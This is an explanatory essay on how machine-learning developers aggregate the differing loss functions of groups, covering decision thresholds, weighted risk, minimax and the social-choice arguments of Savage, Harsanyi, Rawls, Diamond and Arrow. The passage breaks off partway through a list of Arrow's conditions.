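# Combining the loss functions of different groups in machine learning

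## Loss functions, groups and the choice to be made

Combining the loss functions of different groups is a problem at the intersection of machine learning, decision theory and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Most machine-learning systems learn by minimising the average loss, a single number that measures how bad their errors are. The people a system serves often disagree about how bad those errors are. One patient may dread a missed tumour far more than an unnecessary biopsy, while another, who has had two unnecessary biopsies, feels the opposite. The developer usually releases one system for both of them, so somebody has to decide, openly or by default, how their views affect the loss that training minimises.

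### From a loss function to a risk

In supervised learning, a developer has examples with known outcomes and wants a rule that predicts the outcome of new cases. A loss function assigns a number to each pair of prediction and true outcome, and a higher number means a worse result. The simplest one, the zero-one loss, assigns 1 to any error and 0 to a correct prediction. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a fire alarm to explain why this is often the wrong choice. If a house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000, a missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. For a house worth 10,000,000, the ratio is 5,000, so the right loss function for the same alarm depends on who owns it.

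The risk of a model is its average loss over a whole population, including cases nobody has seen yet. Developers cannot compute that, so they compute the average loss on a sample of data, called the empirical risk, and look for the model that makes it smallest. This method is called empirical risk minimisation. The gap between sample and population is a separate problem from disagreement between groups, because the groups could still disagree even if unlimited data closed the gap.

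Minimising average loss is well justified for a single decision-maker. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a loss function follows, in principle, from preferences that satisfy basic axioms of rationality, and that a person with such a loss function and some beliefs about the world can then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. All the preferences in this argument belong to one person. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, concludes that no single ideal measure of accuracy exists in general, because accuracy depends on who is evaluating it.

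### The threshold formula

Consider a screening tool that gives each person a probability p of having some condition and flags some of them for further tests. Suppose that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the people who receive a probability of 0.3, 30% really have the condition. A false alarm costs a, a missed case costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

- Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, because the flag is a false alarm with probability 1 − p.
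- Not flagging the person has an expected cost of pb.

Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when (1 − p)a ≤ pb. Adding pa to both sides gives a ≤ p(a + b), and so the rule is to flag whenever

p ≥ a/(a + b).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version in which correct decisions may also have costs, and a and b are how much more each error costs than the correct decision would have. Elkan also noted that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of a to b, but their absolute size matters when one group's losses are added to another's.

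Suppose three groups use the tool. The ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed case is 1:9 for group A, 1:1 for group B and 4:1 for group C, so their best thresholds are 1/10 = 0.1, 1/2 = 0.5 and 4/5 = 0.8. Only A would flag a person with a probability of 0.3, while both A and B would flag a person at 0.6. The groups can therefore disagree about whom to flag even if they all accept the same probabilities.

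The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a preference from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would opt for a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Any tool with a fixed threshold therefore implies a cost ratio, even if its makers never discussed one. According to *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a threshold of 0.05 in breast cytology weights a missed malignancy about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation, while a threshold of 0.30 weights it only about 2.3 times as heavily.

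Real cost ratios vary a lot. For bankruptcy prediction, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites one estimate that a missed insolvency is as bad as about 35 false alarms, and another that it is as bad as 10 to 50. The range of 10 to 50 corresponds to thresholds from about 9% down to 2%.

Bowel cancer screening provides the clearest evidence of two groups with different losses. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked patients and healthcare professionals to choose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an enhanced one that found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The median patient would accept 4,250 extra false positives for one extra cancer found, and the median professional would accept 1,250. The threshold formula gives thresholds of about 0.02% for patients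 and 0.08% for professionals.

The direction of the gap between patients and professionals is more credible than its size. The highest figure on offer was 4,250, and 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis would not trade at any level. Both thresholds are also below the 0.2% prevalence of cancer that the study assumed, which would imply sending everybody straight to colonoscopy without the scan, and it seems unlikely that many participants had this in mind.

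Groups that differ in their losses need not match demographic groups. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, surveyed 1,018 UK adults and sorted them statistically into classes by their choices. About two-thirds cared mainly about preventing deaths and would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms. Around a quarter weighed benefits against harms, and the remaining 8–10% had less clear priorities. The researchers found no sociodemographic characteristics that consistently predicted a person's class.

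### Why ordinary training already combines the groups

A model's group risk is its average loss over the members of one group, measured with that group's own loss function if it has one. A model's loss vector is the list of its group risks, one for each group. An aggregator is a rule that turns a loss vector into one number, or combines several groups' rankings of the models into one ranking.

Ordinary risk is itself the output of an aggregator. Suppose that everybody belongs to exactly one group. To find the average loss over n people, add up the losses group by group. A group with n_g members and group risk R_g contributes n_g × R_g to the total. Dividing by n gives

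R = Σ (n_g / n) × R_g,

the average of the group risks, weighted by group size. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, use this identity to compare ordinary training with their own method, which adds a penalty when the group risks are far apart. Both minimise a function of the group risks, and the only difference is the choice of aggregator. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) turns the idea into a general recipe: measure the empirical risk of each group, put the results through a chosen function, and pick the model for which that function is lowest. With a single group the recipe reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

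A developer who has never thought about groups has therefore still taken a position on them. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) identifies this position as average utilitarianism, the view that the outcome with the higher average benefit is better, and warns that over-represented groups can dominate the result. A developer can change the weight each group receives. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the weight a planner places on a group's errors from the amount of data available about that group, so a planner can oversample a small group to learn more about it without giving its errors more weight.

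The identity fails when groups overlap, as racial and gender groups do, because some people would count twice. The loss vector can still be defined for overlapping groups, as it is in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018), which shows how to minimise a wide class of functions of it, provided that the number of groups is small.

The developer doesn't need an aggregator if the tool may apply a different threshold to each group. The total loss then splits into one term per group, and the developer can minimise each term separately, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) does for an institution that accepts or rejects applicants. Group A would get its threshold of 0.1, B its 0.5 and C its 0.8. This works only if each group cares only about decisions on its own members, and if the tool can see which group each person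 belongs to and is allowed to use that information. Alabi and colleagues mention loan approval, where it may be illegal for the decision to depend on sex. If the tool has to apply the same rule to everybody, the conflict between the groups returns.

### Three kinds of difference

"The model works badly for group C" can describe different problems. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, advise analysts to specify which component varies between groups, such as the distribution of the data or the decision objective. When combining losses, it helps to distinguish three cases.

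**Groups with the same loss function can still have different best models because their data differ.** *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives a simple example in which the only available models are "always predict 1" and "always predict −1". The first is better for one group and the second for the other, although both groups count errors in the same way. The same conflict arises when phones train a shared model on their users' own data, a setting described in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026). A more flexible model or more informative inputs may remove the conflict, since a model that can tell the two groups' cases apart can give each group the prediction that suits it.

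Groups A and C want different decisions for the same person, given the same probability of illness, because their losses differ. Better data reduces this disagreement only by pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1, where all three thresholds give the same decision. As long as some cases remain uncertain, the groups will want different decisions on some of them. *FedPref* (2025) studies a version of this problem in which all parties have the same objectives but weight them differently.

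**Different views on trading losses between groups.** People who accept the same loss vectors may still disagree about whether a large gain for A justifies a small loss for C. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) represents this choice by a function applied to each group's expected benefit before averaging. A straight line gives the ordinary average. The more sharply the function curves, the more the worse-off groups count, up to a limit associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which only the worst-off group matters. These views need not follow self-interest, and a member of A may well think that C should come first.

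### Three models and four ways to choose

Suppose the developer of the screening tool has three candidate models, M1, M2 and M3, whose loss vectors for groups A, B and C are (1, 2, 9), (6, 6, 6) and (3, 3, 7). These numbers are invented so that reasonable rules disagree, and do not come from the cost ratios above. The arithmetic also assumes that the groups' losses are measured in the same unit, which is open to dispute.

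| Model | A | B | C | Mean, equal weights | Largest group risk | Mean of the two worst-off groups | Mean, weights 20%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | **4.00** | 9 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| M2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | **6** | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| M3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4.33 | 7 | **5.0** | **5.4** |

M1 has the lowest mean group risk when the groups are weighted equally. M2 is the minimax choice because its largest group risk is the smallest. M3 has the lowest average risk over the two worst-off groups, a simple case of conditional value at risk (CVaR). If A and B each make up 20% of the population and C makes up 60%, M3 also has the lowest size-weighted mean, which ordinary training minimises.

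The least controversial requirement for an aggregator is the Pareto condition, which says that if one model is better than another for every group, it must rank above it. A fourth model with losses (4, 4, 8) would therefore have to rank below M3, which has a lower loss for all three groups. Every rule in the table satisfies the condition, since lowering all the entries of a loss vector also lowers its mean, its largest entry and the average of its two largest. However, the condition doesn't determine how to rank M1, M2 and M3, because A and B both rank them M1, M3, M2, while C ranks them in the reverse order.

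When evaluators have different loss functions, Coleman suggests checking whether all the functions rank the candidates in the same way. If so, the exact choice of function does not matter. Otherwise, somebody has to choose weights or some other rule. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) considers taking the loss functions compatible with every stakeholder's launch decisions in a business, but notes that there may be none. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the stakeholders' preference weights into one objective, while acknowledging that other aggregation rules could replace the average.

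Even after a developer chooses the mean, which model is best can still depend on the sizes of the groups. If A and B are the same size, the size-weighted mean loss is lowest for M1 when C makes up less than about 43% of the population, for M3 when C makes up between about 43% and 75%, and for M2 above that.

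## Individual choice over states and collective choice over groups

The best-known argument that a single decision-maker should minimise expected loss comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived this conclusion from a few rules for consistent preference. A loss vector over groups looks much like the tables of outcomes that Savage used, so his argument might seem to apply to groups as well. If a rational person minimises average loss over possible states of the world, perhaps a developer should minimise average loss over the groups.

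### Savage's theory of individual choice

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) describes a decision as a table. The columns are states of the world, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, and exactly one of them is actual. The rows are the acts open to the person, and each cell holds a consequence, which Savage defines broadly as anything that may happen to the person. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten.

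| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

An act is therefore a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four columns, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question.

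Savage then asks which preferences between acts are consistent. His ordering axiom requires the person to rank all the acts from best to worst, with ties allowed. He defends it by introspection. When he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f, he feels much as he does when he finds a contradiction in his beliefs. When he reflects on the three preferences, at least one of them disappears.

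Savage introduces his sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage's formal axiom builds on this idea by requiring the choice between two acts to depend only on the states in which their consequences differ.

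A further axiom requires a consequence to have the same value in every state. A person who would rather own a bathing suit than a tennis racket, unless the picnic turns out to be far from water, seems to be a counterexample. Savage answers that the consequences in his sense are a swim with friends or an afternoon on a hot beach holding a new racket, not owning either item, and the person can value those the same way wherever the picnic is.

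Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain what follows from Savage's full set of seven axioms. A person who satisfies them ranks acts as if by calculating

V(act) = q(s₁)V(x₁) + … + q(s_k)V(x_k),

where x₁ is the consequence of the act in state s₁, q is a probability for each state and V is a utility for each consequence. Only one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences. The utility function is fixed except for its unit and zero point, so aV + b ranks the acts in the same way as V for any positive a and any b. A loss function is the negative of a utility function, as *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* notes, so the person with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected loss.

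The theorem is about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities derived from a person's preferences need not be that person's actual beliefs and desires. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison is sometimes convincing, but other arguments can be better. Treating groups as states adds a second analogy.

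### Wald's rule for choosing without probabilities

Savage's theorem assigns probabilities even to events with no track record. Many statisticians rejected such probabilities, so they needed another way to choose between acts. Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which selects the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. According to Savage, Wald never published a justification for it and said only that it might appeal to some people.

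Savage illustrates the minimax rule with an even-money bet. Accepting the bet gains 1 if some event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, while declining gives 0 either way. He measures loss as excess loss, or regret, which is the gap between the result and the best result available in that state. Accepting then has a loss of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, and declining has the reverse. Each act has a maximum loss of 1, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected loss of 1/2 in both states, so the minimax rule selects the coin toss.

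A person who assigns probabilities to the states never needs to flip the coin. The expected loss of flipping it is the average of the expected losses of the two acts, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

Savage doubted that minimax works as a general rule. He imagined an even-money bet on whether the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Minimax calls for choosing a side by coin toss, but he expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment. He found the rule more acceptable when some act keeps the largest loss small, because the person can then be confident of not losing much, however uncertain the probabilities are.

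The choice between plain loss and excess loss also matters. Suppose a ladder may be defective. Replacing it brings a loss of 1 in either case, while using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 from injury if it isn't. Minimax applied to plain losses requires the owner to replace the ladder, because only replacement guarantees a loss of no more than 1. The owner must still replace it however many free tests have found it sound. Savage considered this absurd and used excess loss instead.

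### States in supervised learning

At least two things can serve as the state in supervised learning. When the screening tool decides whether to flag one person, the state is that person's true condition. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) sets up prediction this way. A decision-maker assigns a treatment t without knowing the outcome y, and averages the loss L(t, y) over the probabilities of y. With two treatments and two outcomes, this average gives the threshold formula a/(a + b).

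When a developer chooses between whole models, the main unknown is the distribution that generates the data. *Bayesian Fairness* (2017) gives the decision-maker a belief over a family of distributions. Each model is then an act, each distribution is a state, and each table entry is the model's risk under that distribution.

Both set-ups assume that somebody can list the states in advance. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for doing this. In principle, a person could try to plan their whole life in one table, but in practice everybody works with what he called small worlds, and he thought choosing one took judgement and experience.

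Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2024), in *Data, Cases and States*, argue that a decision-maker with a data set often has no list of states at all. People collect most data for other purposes, such as taxation or keeping records of trades. The starting point in their theory is a set of past cases, each of which records an action, an outcome and some characteristics of the situation. Characteristics resemble states but are weaker in three respects:

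- A characteristic may not determine the outcome of every action, because nobody has ever tried that action in that situation.
- The recorded characteristics may not cover every possibility.
- One characteristic may lump together several states that have different outcomes.

If doctors follow up only the people the screening tool flags, the data will contain few outcomes for the others, and a relevant symptom may be missing from the records. In Eichberger and Guerdjikova's model, which they apply to classification problems, the decision-maker has to fill such gaps with subjective judgements, including a weight for characteristics not yet observed and a degree of optimism about what is unknown. New data can change the list of characteristics as well as their probabilities, so the state space is partly a result of learning.

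### How groups come to look like states

Groups resemble states in the arithmetic, although in none of these accounts is a group a state. If a case is drawn at random from the population, it belongs to group g with probability n_g/n, which is also the weight that ordinary training gives the group. The size-weighted risk is therefore an expected loss, with groups in place of states.

| Choice over states | Choice over groups |
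|---|---|
| State of the world | Group |
| Loss in that state | Group risk |
| Probability of the state | Weight of the group |
| Expected loss | Weighted average of group risks |
| Largest loss in any state | Largest group risk |

For example, if groups A, B and C make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the population, the average loss of M1 equals the expected loss of one person who faces losses of 1, 2 and 9 in three states with those probabilities.

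Researchers in machine learning use this correspondence explicitly. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (2024) treats the group as a random variable and shows that a balanced objective, which gives every group the same weight, is the expected loss when every group is equally probable.

Savage himself extended the minimax formula from states to people. He considered a group, such as a jury, whose members share a utility function but disagree about probabilities. For each available act, each member calculates how much worse it is, by that member's own beliefs, than the best act available. The group then picks the act for which the largest of these numbers is smallest. The formula is identical to the one for states, but Savage called this "really only a pun, though a fruitful one", because the symbols mean different things in the two settings.

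The rule works well when a good compromise exists. Suppose Peter is sure that 55% of a large electorate voted for a proposal, Paul is sure that 55% voted against it, and they have to place one joint bet on the result. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks their chance of losing the bet is only about 0.0008. Without the sample, the best they could do is toss a coin, and each would think their chance of losing was one half.

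Savage also called the rule flagrantly undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a thousand do. He suggested that minimising the average over members might be more democratic. The minimax rule for group risks likewise ignores how many people are in each group.

### The impartial observer and the original position

In two papers from 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to treat groups as states, which a shared formula alone does not provide. Mongin and Pivato introduce his idea with the example of a poor person who recommends an income distribution that strongly favours the poor. Other people can't tell whether the recommendation is impartial or self-interested. If the person didn't know their own place in the distribution, self-interest could no longer explain the recommendation.

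For a choice between models, Harsanyi's argument runs as follows:

1. A choice is impartial if the chooser makes it as though they didn't know which of the affected people they were.
2. Somebody with no idea who they are should consider it equally likely that they are any of the n people.
3. This observer should choose in the way that a rational individual chooses under risk, by minimising expected loss.
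4. When the observer imagines being a member of C, they should adopt that person's preferences, and so C's loss function.

The observer has a probability of n_g/n of belonging to group g and an expected loss of R_g if they do. An impartial observer should therefore minimise Σ (n_g/n) × R_g, the same size-weighted risk as before, except that each group now uses its own loss function. If the argument works, being unsure who you are is a case of being unsure about the state of the world, and the theory of individual choice covers both. (Harsanyi's separate aggregation theorem reaches a weighted sum without any imagined identities.)

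Rawls used a similar device to reach a different conclusion. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe his original position, in which people choose principles for society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides more than Harsanyi's. Rawls objected that Harsanyi's observer gambles with society's most basic institutions. He rejected equal probabilities and argued that people behind the veil would first secure equal liberties and fair opportunities, and then make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

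Harsanyi replied that absolute priority for the worst off could have extreme consequences, possibly even civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues observe that economists have often applied Rawls's rule to redistributive taxes without getting extreme results, because the need to preserve incentives limits how heavily the rich are taxed.

If C makes up 60% of the population, Harsanyi's observer would choose M3, while a rule based only on the worst-off group selects M2. However, Rawls's principle applies to the basic structure of society, and he measures how people fare by their rights, opportunities, income and similar goods over a lifetime. A screening tool's errors are not among these goods, so a developer who cites Rawls to support minimax is relying on his formula more than his theory.

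Appeals to Harsanyi can also be imprecise. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* compares its balanced objective to the view of an impartial observer. Harsanyi's observer is equally likely to be any person, but the balanced objective corresponds to an observer who is equally likely to belong to any group. This changes the answer in the running example, where equal weights for the three groups favour M1.

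### One state occurs, but every group bears its loss

All three losses in M1's loss vector, (1, 2, 9), occur, and the members of C bear an average loss of 9. If these were instead the losses of an act in three states, only one of them would occur.

This difference undermines the main reason for accepting the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, a person choosing between them can ignore that consequence, because either the state occurs and the choice made no difference, or the state doesn't occur and neither does the consequence. The corresponding principle for groups is that if two models give group C the same loss, the size of that loss should not affect the choice between them.

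Suppose two models have loss vectors (2, 5, c) and (4, 4, c) for groups A, B and C, where c is the same under both. The first always has the lower total. Someone who values equality might still choose the second when c = 4, because all three groups then have the same loss. When c = 9, neither model gives equal losses, and the same person might switch to the first for its lower total. Switching would break the sure-thing principle, but it doesn't seem irrational, because the three groups all bear their losses together and the relation between those losses is something real that a person can care about. The minimax rule also breaks the principle, since it ranks the second model higher when c = 4 and ranks the two equally when c = 9.

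A defender of sums can reply that trade-offs between A and B should not depend on how C is doing. Mongin and Pivato note that this property would simplify policy analysis considerably. But it is a moral position, and Savage's reason for ignoring a shared consequence does not support it.

Losses that occur together also have a total, which can be uncertain. This problem has no counterpart for states, because two states can't occur together. In an example from *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a planner has enough resources to protect two of three buildings fully from an earthquake. If the planner does so, the buildings' chances of survival are (1, 1, 0) and exactly one collapses. If the planner spreads the protection equally, the chances are (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The expected number of collapses is still one, but the actual number depends on how the failures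 are related. If all three buildings stand or fall together, there is a one-third chance of losing them all. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in a classic model of this kind, making the risks more equal always makes the total more uncertain when nobody knows how the individual losses are related.

### Gains and losses in different lives

Rawls's deeper objection, as Fleurbaey and colleagues describe it, was that utilitarianism violates Kant's maxim that individuals are ends in themselves and not just means for promoting the social good. This point is usually called the separateness of persons. One person can accept a loss in some states for a gain in others because both belong to the same life, whereas a loss to one person and a gain to another belong to different lives.

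Model M1 has losses (1, 2, 9) and M3 has losses (3, 3, 7). If these were acts with three equally likely states, it would be reasonable to choose M1 and accept an extra loss of 2 in the third state in return for reductions of 2 and 1 in the first two. But when they are models, groups A and B get the reductions, while the members of group C bear the extra loss and get nothing in return.

The contrast is not complete, because only one state occurs, and a person who chooses M1 and ends up in the third state doesn't receive the savings from the other two either. But that person had a chance of those savings and took the risk for their own sake, while somebody who has always belonged to C never had that chance. The two cases are more alike if people don't yet know which group they will belong to, or if a developer makes many such choices and a different group loses each time. Neither condition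 is guaranteed, and a group that loses every time gains nothing from the averaging.

Harsanyi's observer tries to close the gap by treating every life as one they might be living. Mongin and Pivato question how far anybody can do this. Alice may be able to imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. An observer who gives up all their own preferences also seems to give up their identity, and it becomes unclear who is judging. Rawls raised this objection to Harsanyi's approach, although his own veil of ignorance faces a similar one.

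A utilitarian can accept that persons are separate and still add up their losses. On this view, adding gives each person's loss the same importance, whoever bears it, and doesn't imply that A's gain compensates C. Refusing to add also has a drawback. If C had one member and A and B had a million each, a rule that protected C no matter how much others lost would impose large losses on two million people to spare one person a slightly larger loss. The separateness of persons is a good reason to doubt that the argument from individual choice carries over to groups by itself, but it doesn't show that adding losses is wrong.

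### Probabilities and weights

Savage's probabilities express a person's beliefs, which he proposed to discover by offering a prize. If a person would rather stake their chance of a dollar on the brown egg being good than on the white one, they consider the brown egg more likely to be good. New evidence can change such beliefs and show that they were mistaken.

A group's weight expresses how much its losses should count. A survey might show that C makes up 60% of patients, which gives the probability that the next patient belongs to C. To conclude that C's losses should have 60% of the weight, a developer must also assume that every patient counts equally. A developer using the balanced objective can give three groups a "probability" of one-third each while knowing that their sizes differ, so the "probability" is a decision about each group's importance.

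Harsanyi hoped to derive the weights from ignorance alone. The step from "I have no idea who I am" to equal probabilities relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which has been controversial almost since it was introduced. According to Mongin and Pivato, later writers on the theorem all abandon the principle, which leaves them two options.

One option is to keep the equal weights and defend them as an ethical preference for equality. Mongin and Pivato think that this defeats the purpose of the argument, which was to rely as much as possible on ignorance and as little as possible on ethical assumptions. The other option is to let the observer form subjective probabilities of being each person, as Savage's theory allows. Different observers will then have different probabilities and reach different conclusions. An observer who thinks they are 80% likely to belong to C, and 10%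 likely to belong to each of the other groups, will choose M2, with an expected loss of 6.0 against 6.2 for M3 and 7.5 for M1. All these observers are equally ignorant of who they are, so impartiality is no reason to prefer one observer's conclusion to another's.

Even equal probabilities may not give a unique answer. Mongin and Pivato credit Prasanta Pattanaik with pointing out that impartial observers can also differ in how willing they are to take risks.

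### One loss function or several

In Savage's theory, one utility function covers all the states. In the running example, A considers missed cases worse than false alarms, and C thinks the opposite. If A and C were states, this would describe a person who values the same consequence differently depending on the state, which Savage's axioms rule out.

Some individuals have preferences like that. Mongin and Pivato give the example of somebody who cares how society distributes income under normal conditions, but would be indifferent if the greenhouse effect had nearly destroyed life on Earth. A theory can allow for such preferences, but then the person's choices no longer determine a unique set of probabilities.

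It is easy to see why in the case of groups. In a weighted sum, group g contributes w_g × R_g, where w_g is its weight. Since

w_g × R_g = (2w_g) × (R_g/2),

doubling a group's weight and halving all its losses leaves every ranking of the models unchanged. From a developer's choices alone, nobody can tell whether C has twice the weight or whether C's losses are in units twice as large. A weight therefore has a clear meaning only once the groups' losses share a common unit. Harsanyi's observer needs that unit too, in order to compare the loss of being in A with the loss of being in C.

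The individual case isn't entirely free of this problem. According to Fleurbaey and colleagues, John Roemer showed that one person's utilities in different states play much the same role as the utilities of different people. An expected-utility representation of a person's preferences compares gains across states, but those comparisons need not match how well off the person would be in each state. Groups and states are alike in this respect, which is a reason not to take expected utility as a measure of welfare in either case.

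A practical reply is that nobody has to settle on a single utility function. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica recommends trying several plausible functions, or a whole class of them, and comparing the results. She sees decision theory as a method for thinking through trade-offs, and points out that people who reject it usually judge decisions by standards they haven't stated. Comparing utility functions is a good way to find out how much the disagreement matters, but it can't replace an aggregator when each group's loss function favours a different model and the developer can release only one.

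### Diamond's objection

Suppose that two groups of equal size, A and B, have to share a model. Model X has losses (0, 1), so it serves A perfectly and B badly, and model Y has losses (1, 0). The developer can release X, release Y, or toss a fair coin between them. The losses sum to 1 under either model, and the coin toss gives each group an expected loss of 1/2, which also sums to 1. A utilitarian should therefore be indifferent between the three options. Many people would say that the coin toss is better than releasing X, because it gives B a chance.

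Diamond (1967) used an example of this form against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato cite a version by Mark Machina, in which a mother has two children and one present. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather draw lots than choose one herself.

Preferring the coin toss to releasing X outright violates the sure-thing principle. If heads means X, both options give X when the coin lands heads. When it lands tails, the toss gives Y instead, which is just as good as X because the two differ only in which group does badly. The toss is therefore no better than X in either case, so by the sure-thing principle it can't be better overall. Diamond concluded that expected-utility theory should not govern social choices.

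The losses (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the same as in Savage's even-money bet, where a person with probabilities for the two states gains nothing by flipping a coin to choose. A coin flip is useful when choosing between groups, because B exists whichever way the coin lands and may object if it had no chance of avoiding the loss.

The sum permits the coin toss, as a utilitarian might point out, but only because all three options are exactly tied. If Y's losses were (1.1, 0), the coin toss would have a total of 1.05 and X would have a total of 1, so the sum would favour releasing X outright. Somebody who strongly prefers the coin toss in the original case would probably still prefer it despite the slightly higher total loss.

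Harsanyi first answered that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals do. Amartya Sen responded that this begs the question, because the example is meant to test what those standards are. Harsanyi also replied that a fair lottery has already taken place, an answer Mongin and Pivato consider deeper. Behind the veil of ignorance, everybody was equally likely to end up in A or in B, so a second lottery adds nothing. Taken literally, this seems to make any treatment of B fair, provided that nobody chose their group. Simon Grant and colleagues object to this second reply on the grounds that lotteries over who one is need not obey the same rules as lotteries over what happens.

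Savage's broad definition of a consequence allows another defence of the sure-thing principle. If having no chance is itself bad for B, then B's loss from releasing X outright is more than 1, and the coin toss has the lower total loss. But if the description of a consequence can include how the choice was made, almost any preference can satisfy the principle, so it no longer rules much out.

Egalitarians disagree about the coin as well. It makes the groups' prospects equal, but afterwards one group still has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, just as if the developer had simply released X or Y. Mongin and Pivato describe an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which the option with more equal prospects has less equal outcomes. In terms of losses, one option gives (1, 3) for certain, and the other tosses a coin between (0, 4) and (4, 0). The coin toss gives both groups an expected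 loss of 2, but it leaves a gap of 4 between them, while the certain option leaves a gap of 2. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the certain option, and say that policymakers should focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

A developer can avoid part of this conflict by tossing the coin more often. If a single toss decides which model everybody uses for years, one group does badly throughout. If the tool instead chooses between X and Y at random for each patient, each group's actual average loss will be close to 1/2 over many patients. The choice is then between (0, 1) and roughly (0.5, 0.5). Both kinds of egalitarian can favour the second, although the total loss is still the same for both options. Some unfairness remains, since two patients in the same group with the same symptoms may now receive different decisions because of a coin toss.

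## Impossibility results for combining groups' rankings of models

A developer who doubts that the groups' losses are in the same unit could use only each group's ranking of the models, for instance by letting the groups vote on each pair of models.

### Majority cycles

Suppose that three new models, N1, N2 and N3, have these loss vectors:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
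| N2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| N3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A and B both have a lower loss under N1 than under N2, so a majority of the three groups prefers N1 to N2. A and C prefer N2 to N3, and B and C prefer N3 to N1. Whichever model the developer releases, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the developer holds the votes one after another and keeps the winner each time, the order of the votes determines the result. N3 is the final winner if the first vote is between N1 and N2, but N1 is if the first vote is between N2 and N3.

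According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. M1, M2 and M3 produce no cycle because A and B both rank them M1, M3, M2, which gives a majority on every pair. M1 wins, although it gives C a loss of 9.

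### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied voting rules one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule should meet, and asked in 1951 which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form. For models and groups, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of group rankings.
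- Ordering: the result is a ranking of all the models, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every group strictly prefers one model to another, the collective ranking does too.
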